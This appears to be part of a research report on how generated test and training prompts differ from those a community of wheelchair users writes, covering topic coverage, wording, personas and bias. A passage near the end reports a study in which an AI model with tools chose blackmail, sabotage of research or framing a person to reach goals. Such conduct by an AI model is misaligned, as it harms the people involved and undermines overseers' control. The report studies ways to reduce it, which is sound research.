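In Kucia and Gawlik's comparison at a Warsaw university, the students' questions were more concentrated on a few topics than the generated ones, although mode collapse should make generated prompts cluster. The students' three most common categories made up 59% of their questions, compared with 37% for the generated questions. The generated questions drew on 165 different web pages and documents, while the students' questions drew on 53. One page, the academic calendar, answered a quarter of the student questions that had an answer.

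The generator spread its questions because it wrote them from the faculty's documents, and a page that nobody reads can supply as many questions as the timetable. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the developer sets up the job. A generator that chooses its own topics returns to the most likely ones, while one that works through documents or headings gives each a similar share, and neither method accounts for how often people ask about each topic.

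The grid of topics and rules recommended earlier has the same side effect. If each of the association's seven kinds of situation had an equal share, prompts about repairs would be too rare and prompts about hobbies too common. The grid still reduces the total variation distance from members' prompts from 0.65 to 0.18, and reweighting can correct the remainder.

Reweighting can't supply questions that the documents don't answer, however. Kucia and Gawlik could not match 157 of the 322 student questions (49%) to any page because they depended on the student's own circumstances, needed live information, or were too vague. Every generated question had an answer in the documents because the generator had started from them. Likewise, if a wheelchair user asks when the shop will finish her repair, no leaflet contains the date. The chatbot should say that it doesn't know and suggest how to find out,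 but prompts written from leaflets would never test whether it does.

Official documents may also organise a subject differently from how the people who need it would. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which migrants grouped their questions by everyday topics such as banking, transport and healthcare, while advisers thought in official steps, such as getting a residence permit before a bank account. A model generating questions from government guides would probably follow the advisers' order, although the research didn't involve generated questions.

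### Specificity

*Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues, 2024) compared questions from people and GPT-4 Turbo on the same topics, so any differences came from how each handled those topics. Twelve native speakers of Indonesian or Sundanese, a regional language of Indonesia, wrote quiz questions about everyday life from a list of 750 concepts covering food, places, culture, history and activities. GPT-4 Turbo generated questions from the same list. For the concept "crackers", one person asked about *kerupuk rambak*, a particular local kind, while GPT-4 Turbo generated "What is the common primary ingredient of crackers?"

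The people used 8,596 distinct words, 29% more than the model's 6,677. Much of this gap comes from the size of the two sets, because the people's had 2,997 questions and the model's only 2,246 after filtering. The number of distinct words in a text usually grows a little faster than the square root of its length, so if the questions were equally long, the extra third would by itself give the people 15 to 22% more distinct words. The remaining gap is small, and the cracker questions illustrate the difference between the sets better than the word counts do.

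The Yahoo! questions show a similar contrast. Under family and relationships, someone in Argentina asked, "Do I miss someone with whom I didn't have a relationship?" Llama 3 8B, writing as an Argentinian, generated "How to balance individual freedom with family responsibilities?" The second question could be the title of a magazine article, while the first must have come from a particular person with someone in mind. As with the mistakes in the *TALES* stories, the cause may not be a lack of knowledge.

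People's questions are more particular, but they are often less complete. Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026), in *KrishokChat*, collected 1,000 questions from farmers in Bangladesh, 300 of them in interviews and the rest from Facebook groups and a question site. They describe the questions as short, colloquial and often half-specified. A farmer may not name the crop, presumably because he is standing in it, or may ask for a dose of pesticide without giving the facts that a safe answer requires. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes patients' questions in much the same way, as short, in everyday words and missing critical clinical context. (Its comparison is with medical exam questions, so it shows only what real questions look like.)

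Generated text, by contrast, tends to include all the context a stranger would need but few details that only an insider would know. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), researchers practised interviews on simulated people. One said that the answers "covered everything", which left her with hardly any follow-up questions, whereas real interviewees reveal things bit by bit. If the association's generator always supplies the model of chair, the length of the wait and the terms of the warranty, the chatbot never has to ask for them.

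Developers can make generated prompts vaguer more easily than they can add missing local knowledge. Reza and colleagues generated 16,896 questions that each lacked important information, so the right response was to ask for it. A developer can tell a generator to leave the crop out of a farming question, but has to know about *kerupuk rambak* before asking for a question about it.

### Form

The clearest measured difference is length. Students in Warsaw wrote questions averaging 6.8 words, while generated questions averaged 15.7. A randomly chosen generated question would be longer than a randomly chosen student question about 96% of the time. A typical generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?", while students wrote "Timetable?" or "Session end date?" The real gap may be smaller, because Kucia and Gawlik collected the students'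 questions in a survey and suspect that people put less effort into a survey than into a conversation.

Question length affected which version of the chatbot's search looked best. The chatbot had to find the right page before it could answer, and the researchers tested three versions of its search. The right page was among the top five results for 82 to 90% of the generated questions, but for only 53 to 55% of the students' questions that had a page. A version that added keyword matching did best on the generated questions, which contained plenty of keywords. On the students' questions, it was no better than the same search without keyword matching and took 1.7 times as long. A developer who tested only on the generated questions would have chosen this slower version with no benefit to students. A program that always returned the five most requested pages, whatever the question, would have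 matched the best score on the students' questions.

In Bombieri and colleagues' study, posts written by models and posts written by people with disabilities differed more in plot than in length. The models' posts averaged 238 tokens and the people's averaged 208. The models' posts moved from a challenge through growth to acceptance, so a prompt with that plot would present a problem that was already partly resolved. Many of the people's posts described exhaustion or frustration and ended there.

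People who work with those in distress also find simulated clients too tidy. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts judged a simulated client too agreeable, shallow in its topics and too grammatically polished. Users of the system in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), which trains counsellors, wanted its simulated patients to show more resistance and ambivalence, because most seemed ready to change. Many users, particularly students, also praised the patients' realism, so people with little experience of real patients may be poor judges of it. These are opinions about whole conversations, but they are consistent with Mehri and colleagues' finding that simulated users lack terse, businesslike messages.

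Borah and colleagues scored the style of their questions in four ways and found that the models' questions were more open-ended, while people's were more ambiguous and more cohesive. A question is *open-ended* if it begins with a word like "why" or "how" and has no direct factual answer. *Ambiguity* measures how many words have several meanings or grammatical roles, and another score counts rhetorical devices such as repetition and metaphor. *Cohesion* measures how well consecutive sentences connect. People may have scored higher on cohesion only because they more often added background, since a one-sentence question has no consecutive sentences to connect.

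The more important result is that scores varied much less from country to country for models (standard deviation 0.029) than for people (0.0785). Changing the country in the instruction therefore changed the models' style much less than style differs between real people from different countries. Chance exaggerates the gap, because some countries had as few as 52 questions from people, while each model wrote 160 per country in each of three runs. For a yes-or-no score such as open-endedness, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 0.045 for people and 0.023 for models. Even if all four scores were that noisy, removing the noise would leave about 0.065 for people and 0.018 for models, so the models' style probably does vary less by country.

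The models' style was closest to people's in Western countries and furthest in East Asia, but it is less certain that models imitate Westerners best. The researchers used Google Translate on questions in other languages, while the models seem to have written in English, and the researchers warn that translation may lose some rhetorical devices.

Generated prompts contain different mistakes from the ones people make. Reza and colleagues acknowledge that their generated questions lack the spelling variation and mixing of languages found in farmers' messages, although the generator wrote in six dialects. When Putri and colleagues checked samples of GPT-4 Turbo's questions, 69% of the Indonesian ones had no errors, compared with 51% of the Sundanese ones. Some of the Sundanese questions were stilted, and about 7% slipped into Indonesian. Prompts generated in a less common language may therefore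 lack members' typos but contain errors that members would not make.

A model trained on generated questions may also perform poorly on real ones. Reza and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on their generated questions and scored its answers by counting the words they shared with reference answers. On new generated questions about general farming knowledge, it scored 0.31, and the best of five other models scored 0.17. On the farmers' own questions, it scored 0.12 and came third, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 0.22. Wording alone can't explain this result, since the farmers' questions also differed in subject.

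### Disclosure of identity

A generator tends to repeat the community's name in the prompts it writes. When playing the role of a French person, Llama 3 8B generated the question "What role do public holidays and celebrations play in French society?" Someone living in France would have little reason to add "French", so the question sounds more like one from a visitor or a textbook.

Real people often asked about other countries. Someone in Britain wondered how the world would differ if Britain had won the War of 1812, and someone in Brazil asked which side others would cheer for in a war between the United States and Russia. Llama's questions mostly stayed within the assigned country and avoided controversy. Borah and colleagues based this contrast on reading examples, not on a count. Their instruction to write from a "cultural context" probably also contributed to the contrast.

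Nobody seems to have compared how often a community's real prompts and generated ones mention the writer's identity. The closest figures come from Ghosal and colleagues, who studied queer characters but had no real conversations for comparison. The association could easily make the comparison itself, provided it asks members for the last thing they typed to a chatbot. If it asks for "a prompt from a wheelchair user", members will probably mention the wheelchair more often than they normally do.

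Whether a prompt mentions a wheelchair also affects what it tests. Suppose a member who uses a wheelchair types "2 days in lisbon what should i see" without mentioning it. A good answer might say which sights have steep steps, or ask whether that matters. If every generated prompt begins "As a wheelchair user", the test doesn't show how the chatbot answers members who don't mention it. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) describes a generator of medical questions that randomly includes or omits parts of a patient's background. The association's developer could randomly include or omit the wheelchair in the same way.

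### Training a model on people's questions

Borah and colleagues also tried to make one model, Llama 3 8B, generate questions more like those people write. They fine-tuned it for Brazil, the UK and the Philippines on questions from Yahoo! Answers, from a Reddit forum for each country, or from both. There were too few Yahoo! questions, so they added reworded versions to reach 1,000 per country, replacing words with synonyms and changing the word order.

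The researchers compared two training tasks. In one, the model learned to write a question that someone from the country might ask. In the other, GPT-4o invented a remark that could have come before each real question, and the model learned to respond to the remark with that question. They also compared retraining the whole model with training only an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers added to the model while its own numbers stay fixed.

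Fine-tuning consistently narrowed the gap between the model's style and people's, by up to half. The best version used an adapter, the Reddit questions and the invented remarks. The researchers trained it on Reddit and compared it with Yahoo! questions, so it did not succeed by memorising the test.

Topics improved less reliably. The correlation with people's ranking rose from 0.26 to 0.43 after training on Reddit questions and to 0.32 after training on both sources, but no other version beat the original model with an ordinary instruction. The researchers tested up to 24 combinations, and each correlation depends on 16 topics in three countries, so a rise of 0.17 could be due to chance. Brazil, the UK and the Philippines are also among the nine countries whose top topics are in alphabetical order, so it is unclear what the higher correlation measures. A developer who fine-tunes a generator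 on posts from a wheelchair users' forum can expect the prompts to sound more like members' own, but should still set the share of each topic directly.

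## Does a narrow set of prompts harm the model trained or tested on it?

The differences between generated prompts and those community members write themselves matter only if they leave members worse off. A narrow test set harms members by giving the developer a false score. Training on a narrow set harms them only if the model fails to apply a rule it learned to situations not in the training set, and the evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

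### When the wrong chatbot wins

Suppose the association's developer is choosing between two chatbots. The first follows the rules 95% of the time on access, work and health but only 50% of the time on other topics. The second follows them 85% of the time on every topic. The first scores higher on the 240 generated prompts, 95% to 85%, because they cover only access, work and health. It scores lower on members' own questions, 68% to 85%, because 60% of those are about other topics.

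*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) describes a similar problem in the search system of Denmark's national encyclopedia. The system's logs gave the researchers real queries to compare with generated ones, though it is not a chatbot with a community's rules. They tested several ways of searching the encyclopedia's 240,000 articles. A "hybrid" method, which takes little compute, combines keyword matching with embeddings. HyDE, which takes much more, has a language model write an imaginary answer and then looks for articles that resemble it. If a search finds nothing, the system gives no answer, so its quality depends mostly on how often it finds something.

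The researchers ran 1,000 real queries and three sets of 1,000 queries that a model had generated from the articles. They conclude that the generated queries implied that a language model's help was needed in over 90% of cases, but only 27.8% of real queries needed it. The hybrid search had already found sources for the other 72.2%.

That contrast is probably too large, because the two percentages seem to have been calculated differently. In one generated set of short keyword phrases, HyDE found sources for about 94% of queries. The hybrid search was 32.9 percentage points behind, so it failed on roughly 39%, which is the figure to compare with 27.8%. The generated queries were still misleading, since HyDE's lead on real queries was only 14.2 points. A developer who relied on the generated queries would have overestimated the benefit of HyDE, which took 96 seconds per answer instead of 37.

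Real users mostly typed the name of a topic, such as "Human anatomy", which keyword matching can easily match to the right article. The generated queries were longer and used a wider vocabulary, so they made keyword matching look less useful than it was. Generated questions in Kucia and Gawlik's Warsaw study had the opposite effect. Developers therefore can't correct the score on a generated test by subtracting a fixed amount.

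### Varying diversity while holding size fixed

Larger training sets usually help, so a fair comparison has to keep the size constant. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, came close to this with school maths problems. They gave GPT-4.1 between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in a standard collection and had it write variations until each set was nearly as large as the original. The narrowest set contained a great many versions of a handful of problems. (The most varied set was about 10% smaller than the narrowest, so size can't explain its advantage.)

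They scored each set's diversity against a reference set. Let $W$ be the total cost of turning the generated mix into the reference mix, where moving an item costs more the further it has to go in meaning. Let $N$ be the cost of only moving each generated item to its nearest reference item, and $\kappa$ the average distance between two reference items. Then

$$\text{diversity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{W-N}{\kappa}\right).$$

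In the association's case, $W$ equals the total variation distance, 0.65, if any two different kinds of situation are a distance of 1 apart. $N$ is zero because every generated prompt matches something members ask, and $\kappa$ is 0.83. The generated set scores 0.46, while a set with members' exact proportions would score 1.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama model on each maths set. Accuracy on new problems rose with the diversity score, with a correlation of 0.973. This is limited evidence for the score, because there were only seven sets and any score that rises steadily with the number of starting problems would correlate strongly. A more informative result is that a model trained on one generated variation of every original problem did better than a model trained on the originals. The narrow sets' weaker results therefore came from their narrowness, not from being written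 by a model.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, also found that model performance generally improved with diversity. They drew sets of 10,000 examples each from 117,000 public ones and varied diversity in six ways, some affecting the instructions and others the answers. Performance improved most strongly with fine-grained variety in the answers. A developer who writes varied prompts but answers them all from one template may lose part of the benefit.

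### Learning from one kind of conversation

Conversations between experts and the people they help are closer to a community's prompts than maths is. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) generated maths tutoring sessions in two steps. A small planning model chose the sequence of moves, such as a student's confusion followed by a tutor's question, and a language model wrote the words.

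They trained the planner in two ways with the same reward for realistic plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the plans with the highest reward. A *generative flow network* learns to produce each plan with probability proportional to its reward, so a plan with half the reward of another appears half as often instead of disappearing. For comparison, they also had a language model write whole conversations without a planner.

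The researchers trained simple classifiers on each set to recognise how a session had gone, then tested them on real sessions. The scores below are for conversations written by GPT-5.6 Terra, run from 0 to 1, and weight common and rare outcomes equally.

| Training conversations | Confusion resolved | Student had a breakthrough | Drifted off topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
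| Flow network | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Language model alone | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| None (always guess the commoner outcome) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The reinforcement-learning set shows how extreme narrowness can harm a classifier. Its conversations were more realistic than those from the language model alone, but nearly all were of one type. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores $p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of sessions for which that answer is right. The 0.37 in the bottom row means that the more common outcome occurred in about 59% of sessions, so always guessing the rarer one would score 0.41/1.41, or 0.29. The reinforcement-learning classifier also scored 0.29, so it had probably learned to always guess the rarer outcome, which was wrong in about 59% of sessions.

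By the same formula, only about 8% of real sessions drifted off topic. Training on real conversations helped a classifier recognise these sessions, but training on any of the generated sets helped little. The flow network's advantage over the language model alone also varied. On breakthroughs, it was 0.12 when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the words, compared with 0.01 in the table.

The association couldn't easily copy this method, because the planner was trained on 2,500 real tutoring conversations. Asthana and colleagues trained only classifiers and left chatbots for future work. A gap in fine-tuning should harm a chatbot less, because it has already been trained on a great deal of text about wheelchairs, while a classifier starts with little knowledge of tutoring.

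### Can generated text make a model more biased?

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model repeatedly on its own writing. They first trained it on 27,752 real biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, the model received the first 30 tokens of each biography, wrote the rest and trained on the result. After each round, they had it read unseen real biographies and choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. They then combined the accuracy gaps between men and women in each profession into one average.

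The gap grew from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points. In a control model that kept training on the real biographies, it stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points. The change was clearest for nurses. The model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses at the start and 43 points less often at the end.

The effect wasn't steady, however. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and had fallen back to 13.5 by the fifth. The researchers also argue that bias grows before general ability declines much, but their control model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 35%, almost as low as the 32% scored by the model trained on its own biographies. Repeated training on a small collection probably explains most of that decline.

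In the study, bias grew while vocabulary variety changed little. The study therefore doesn't isolate narrowness as the cause of the bias, but it gives one more reason not to rely on word-variety scores, which can look normal while bias grows.

The evidence for mixing in human-written text as a precaution is indirect. Proskurina and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced model collapse. In their own experiment, bias grew even though human-written openings made up almost half of the average biography. Model collapse is also less of a risk for the association, which would normally train only once. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that, as more text is added, vocabulary grows much faster in human-written text than in generated text, so a few member-written prompts might contribute more than their number suggests. But a wider vocabulary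 doesn't guarantee a wider range of situations, and none of these studies shows how many members' prompts to mix into 2,400 generated ones.

### Learning the reason for a rule

A model may not need training on every situation if it learns why a rule exists. For example, it could learn that members want practical steps first because they already hear plenty of sympathy and still need a broken chair fixed.

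Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it controlled tools and could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different data and counted how often each copy still chose the harmful action.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
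|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with the same kind of reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set contained no scenarios in which the AI itself was tempted, yet it worked as well as a set of dilemmas 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. Training on the dilemmas did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits of its behaviour, while the model trained on advice did best on them overall.

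Revising the answers reduced harmful choices much more than revising the prompts did. When the researchers didn't have Claude revise each prompt, the rate of harmful choices rose only to 2%, within the margin of error. When they didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%. The association might therefore gain more from having members improve the reasoning in 100 answers than from generating another 1,000 prompts.

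But the range of prompts may still matter, because the researchers didn't test a narrow set of advice. They had split the constitution into sections and generated scenarios for each, so even the unrevised prompts were varied.

Claude's original failure may also have come from narrow training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chats without tools, and the model misbehaved when it had tools. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where training has gaps, a model falls back on habits from the text it first learned from, which in this case included science fiction about dangerous AIs. When they added tools and more varied background instructions to existing training chats, without changing the users' messages, behaviour on the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools weren't useful for the tasks. If the same thing happens with community rules, a chatbot that hasn't been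 trained on repair questions might fall back on how outsiders write about wheelchair users and begin with condolences.

### How far does the lesson carry?

Writing for another team at Anthropic seven months later, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not a controlled comparison, but it draws on experience with newer models. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models and say they lack systematic evidence about larger ones.

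The two accounts are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* contains an example of each outcome. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than later models did.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, many researchers have defined these problems and built public tests for them, while no such tests exist for "Treat the person as the authority on their own body and chair."

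Following a community's rules also takes factual knowledge that following a rule against blackmail doesn't. A chatbot that understands why members want practical steps may put them first in an answer about a late repair, but still get the repair shop's obligations wrong. Knowing the reasons for a rule also leaves its limits unclear. If a member is the authority on her own wheelchair, that might mean the chatbot should accept her diagnosis of a faulty motor, or only that it shouldn't question whether she needs the chair. The association could settle this with a few examples about repairs, but the question would never come up in prompts about ramps.

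Using the same generator for both training and testing would be especially risky, because the chatbot would be trained on prompts about access, work and health and then tested on the same topics. Kutasov and colleagues similarly say that training on cases like those in their test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Even if the association can afford only generated prompts for training, it should test on prompts that members wrote.

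### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures whether a chatbot serves members worse when its training prompts omit their situations. An experiment could settle this fairly directly. Researchers would train three copies of one model on equally large sets of prompts. The first copy would get a narrow set, with the generator's usual 70% about access, and the second would get a set covering all seven kinds of situation. The third would get the narrow set with answers that explain the reasons behind each rule. Members would then judge the three chatbots' answers to real prompts about repairs, paperwork, family and hobbies, without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer.

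If the third chatbot did as well as the one with the full range, narrow prompts would matter much less for training than earlier sections of this report might suggest. But the experiment needs more prompts than the association has. Suppose the broadly trained chatbot follows the rules 80% of the time in those four kinds of situation and the narrowly trained one 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need each chatbot to answer about 135 prompts, or somewhat fewer if both answer the same ones. Only 36 of the association's 60 prompts fall into those four kinds, so it would have to collect more or pool its prompts with other wheelchair users' groups.

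## Does giving the generator a persona help?

A popular way to widen a set of prompts is to have the generator write as a different person each time. The description of that person is a *persona*, such as "a retired bus driver who uses a power chair and lives with his daughter". The association's developer would follow four steps:

1. Draw a persona from a collection, or have a model write one.
2. Give the generator the persona and ask for a message that this person might send to a chatbot.
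3. Repeat with other personas until there are enough prompts.
4. Delete prompts that are nearly identical.

The persona is part of the text that the generator continues, so calls with different personas start from different probabilities. For example, the generator is more likely to write a question about pensions when the persona is a retired bus driver, and about student housing when it is a 19-year-old.

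*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the large-scale version with Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas that software compiled from web data. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a larger collection of 8.3 billion records, about one for every person alive. The records share a list of 1,290 attributes.

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) used Persona Hub to make training data. They gave GPT-4o each persona once, favoured experts in fields such as medicine and law, and kept only prompts that were challenging, safe and informative. They then trained a small Llama model on different sets of 10,000 examples and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-adjusted win rate was 14% with prompts from a generator without personas, 22% with easy persona prompts and 31% with expert-level persona prompts. Personas seem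 to have helped, but much of the gain came from difficulty. A difficulty filter would suit the association badly, because it would probably reject a prompt such as "chair STILL at shop. what now".

### Variety between people and within one life

Members differ from one another, but each of them also asks about many things. Someone who writes about a broken joystick on Monday may want help with a tax form on Tuesday. To see which sort of variety personas produce, the developer could generate ten prompts from each of 24 personas and sort all 240 into kinds of situation. Let $D$ be the chance that two prompts drawn from the whole set are of different kinds, and $W$ the average chance for two prompts drawn from the same persona:

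$$D = 1-\sum_i q_i^2 \qquad W = \frac1m\sum_{s=1}^{m}\Big(1-\sum_i q_{i\mid s}^2\Big).$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of kind $i$ in the whole set, $q_{i\mid s}$ is its share of the prompts from persona $s$, and $m$ is the number of personas. $D$ is never smaller than $W$, and the difference between them is what the personas contribute.

For the association's original generated set, $D$ is 46%, compared with 83% for members' prompts. If adding personas left $D$ at 46% and $W$ were 44%, the personas would contribute only 2 points, because every imagined person would ask mostly about access. If $D$ instead rose to 80% but $W$ were 5%, the set would be almost as varied as members' prompts, but each persona would have one concern. The nurse would always ask about health and the father about his children. This wouldn't harm any single prompt, but the most prominent word in a persona would decide the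 topic, so a problem that nobody wrote into a persona wouldn't come up. A developer who uses each persona only once can't distinguish either case from a set in which people have several concerns.

*The Chameleon's Limit* makes a similar calculation for writing style. Eight models each wrote three self-introductions for each of 1,144 personas with 26 attributes. In seven of the models, differences between personas accounted for less than half of the variation in style, and the rest was among introductions by the same persona.

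The study also gave the personas a personality questionnaire that 2,058 real people had answered. The researchers counted how many of these people had at least one persona with very similar answers. The share ranged from 6% to 80%, depending on the model. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 helped little, and the researchers say the size of collections such as Persona Hub and MatrAIx won't solve the problem. Some of the gap may come from the personas themselves, because the researchers combined attributes at random to create unusual people, while the real answers came from ordinary survey participants.

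Models that followed their personas closely also exaggerated them. In every model that scored high on following its personas, personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than 6 standard deviations on average. Among people, a difference of 2 standard deviations between groups would be huge. Yet on 131 moral questions, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers. There were no human answers to these questions, so the right figure is unknown. A model can therefore exaggerate one attribute and almost ignore another, and the developer can't tell from the persona which will happen.

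### What personas do to wording

Kambhatla and colleagues compared two sets of prompts built from Persona Hub with two sets written by people. The human sets were less repetitive on all five measures. When compressed, for instance, the generated files shrank to about a third of their size and the human ones to about 40%. This shows that a billion personas don't guarantee as much variety as human writing. But the comparison included no prompts generated without personas, so it doesn't show whether personas helped.

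Their other experiment tested personas more directly, although the personas described who answered a prompt instead of who sent it. Two models answered 100 creative-writing prompts with and without personas. The gains depended on model size. With detailed personas, the larger model, DeepSeek-V3, repeated fewer long phrases across its answers, and its repetition score fell from 0.86 to 0.59. Llama 3.3, about a tenth of the size, repeated more of them, and its score rose from 1.89 to 2.50. Limiting the length of the answers worked far better than personas in both models, lowering the score to 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.52 for Llama 3.3.

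Adding detail to the personas hardly changed how varied the text was. "A PR manager" produced text about as varied as a PR manager with insights into press releases for influencers. The more detailed the writing prompt was, the less difference the persona's detail made. The association would probably see something similar, because an instruction like "write a complaint about a late repair" leaves little for a persona to change.

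Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, studied that case for a British website that sells cars. They gave six generators the details of a search, such as a make, a maximum price and a mileage limit, and asked each to write what a shopper might type. They tested nine designs for the instruction, some of which added personality traits, vague adjectives like "reliable", or a demographic profile based on a postcode. Others asked for the grammar of real searches, which are often just a noun phrase or a fragment.

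The researchers trained a parser on each design's queries. A parser here is a small program that turns a query back into search settings. They scored the parsers on 1,214 queries that people had written for the study. They also measured how far the generated queries were from 15,304 that shoppers had typed on the live site. Three judge models then checked the generated queries that every parser got wrong and marked those that didn't match the original search.

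| Added to the instruction | Parser score (out of 100) | Distance from real queries | Failed queries that judges marked as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.0 | 902 | 32% |
| Personality | 78.0 | 927 | 28% |
| Adjectives | 77.7 | 945 | 33% |
| Search grammar | 76.9 | 842 | 38% |
| Demographic profile | 79.2 | 894 | 37% |
| Personality, adjectives and grammar | 79.6 | 813 | 42% |

Every addition improved the parser, but adding personality alone moved the queries further from what shoppers type. It made them longer and more often in the first person, while half of real queries had three words or fewer. The parser still improved, probably because the people in the study had also written long queries. Their queries averaged 14 words, and most of the participants had first read a description of an imagined shopper. No parser was scored on real searches, so the gains may be smaller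 on the live site. The researchers also didn't test an equally long instruction without a persona, so the extra text may explain some of the improvement.

Some of the added variety was wrong. The most common error was leaving out a search condition, often because the generator had dropped a small word like "under" to sound more like a search. Demographic profiles also led the generator to add conditions from the persona. In one case the original search had no location or price, but Gemini 3.1 wrote "cheapest Volvo XC40 SUV 2018 or newer within 30 miles of Doncaster", taking the town and the preference for low prices from the persona. The percentages in the table are probably too high, since a researcher who checked 100 of the failed queries agreed with only 60% of the errors the judges reported. They also cover only the hardest tenth of the queries.

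For the association, this kind of leak might put a detail from the persona, such as a power chair, into a prompt meant to be about a manual one. People may also write very little on the live site. One typical query that Ventirozos and colleagues list reads, in full, "wheelchair accessible". A generator with a rich persona would probably write more.

### Labels, names and interviews

The way a prompt tells the model which persona to adopt affects how much the model stereotypes. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. They used the marked-words method, which finds words that set one group's texts apart, and measured how much each group's texts varied in meaning. Nonbinary personas had the most marked words and the least variety. Hispanic and Middle Eastern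 personas also did worse than other racial groups on both measures.

The researchers gave the identity in three ways: with a label ("a Hispanic woman"), a category and a value ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They also set up the role in three ways: with an instruction beginning "You are", with one beginning "Think of", or with a short interview for the model to continue, in which the person had already answered questions about race and gender.

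Names and interviews produced the fewest marked words in all five models. The difference was clearest in how often the models switched to another language when writing as Hispanic people, even though every instruction was in English. The table shows how often Gemma 3 did this in self-descriptions.

| Identity given by | "You are" | "Think of" | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 36.5% | 69.5% | 0% |
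| Category and value | 22.8% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Name | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The interview didn't completely solve the problem. With labels, the smaller Llama model switched languages in 8% of its texts after a "You are" prompt and in 13% after an interview.

Names may reduce stereotypes partly because they give the model less information about the group. Lutz and colleagues also had the models answer opinion surveys, on which real groups differ. With labels, the interview reduced the average distance between the best model's answers and the real group's from 0.14 to 0.12. With names, the distance stayed at 0.14. Names can also mislead the model. One model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", whose surname the researchers had chosen to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

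No surname suggests that someone uses a wheelchair, so only the interview could work for the association. The developer might write one in which someone describes an ordinary week and mentions the chair once, between a shift at work and a child's football match. Nobody seems to have tested this for disability. A bigger model may not help either, since two of the largest models in the study, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, had the most marked words and the least varied texts. Larger models were less repetitive in Kambhatla and colleagues' experiment, but less repetition doesn't necessarily mean less stereotyping.

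### Changing only the nationality

Developers may reuse a good persona for other communities by editing only a line or two. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (Xu and Abdullah, 2026) tested this approach with 12 English-language personas of people with depression, which earlier researchers had validated clinically. Xu and Abdullah changed only the nationality and language to make Chinese, Bangladeshi and Indian versions that spoke Mandarin, Bengali and Hindi. A model playing a therapist interviewed every persona. Judge models then read the conversations of two personas at a time and decided which persona was more severely depressed.

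The judges did best in English. The small model DeepSeek-R1-8B picked correctly in 98% of English pairs (excluding ties), but in only 67% of Hindi pairs and 63% of Bengali pairs. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model scored 45% in Bengali, which is worse than chance. Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing these two settings isn't enough to preserve the signs of depression.

Much of the drop probably came from the judges. GPT-4o-mini read the same Bengali conversations and got 92% right, compared with 95% in English, a difference of two pairs out of 66. The Bengali conversations must therefore have contained signs of depression. Its results in Mandarin (86%) and Hindi (88%) were weaker, which may mean that those conversations lost some of the signs, but Xu and Abdullah didn't run significance tests and acknowledge that they can't separate bad conversations from bad judging.

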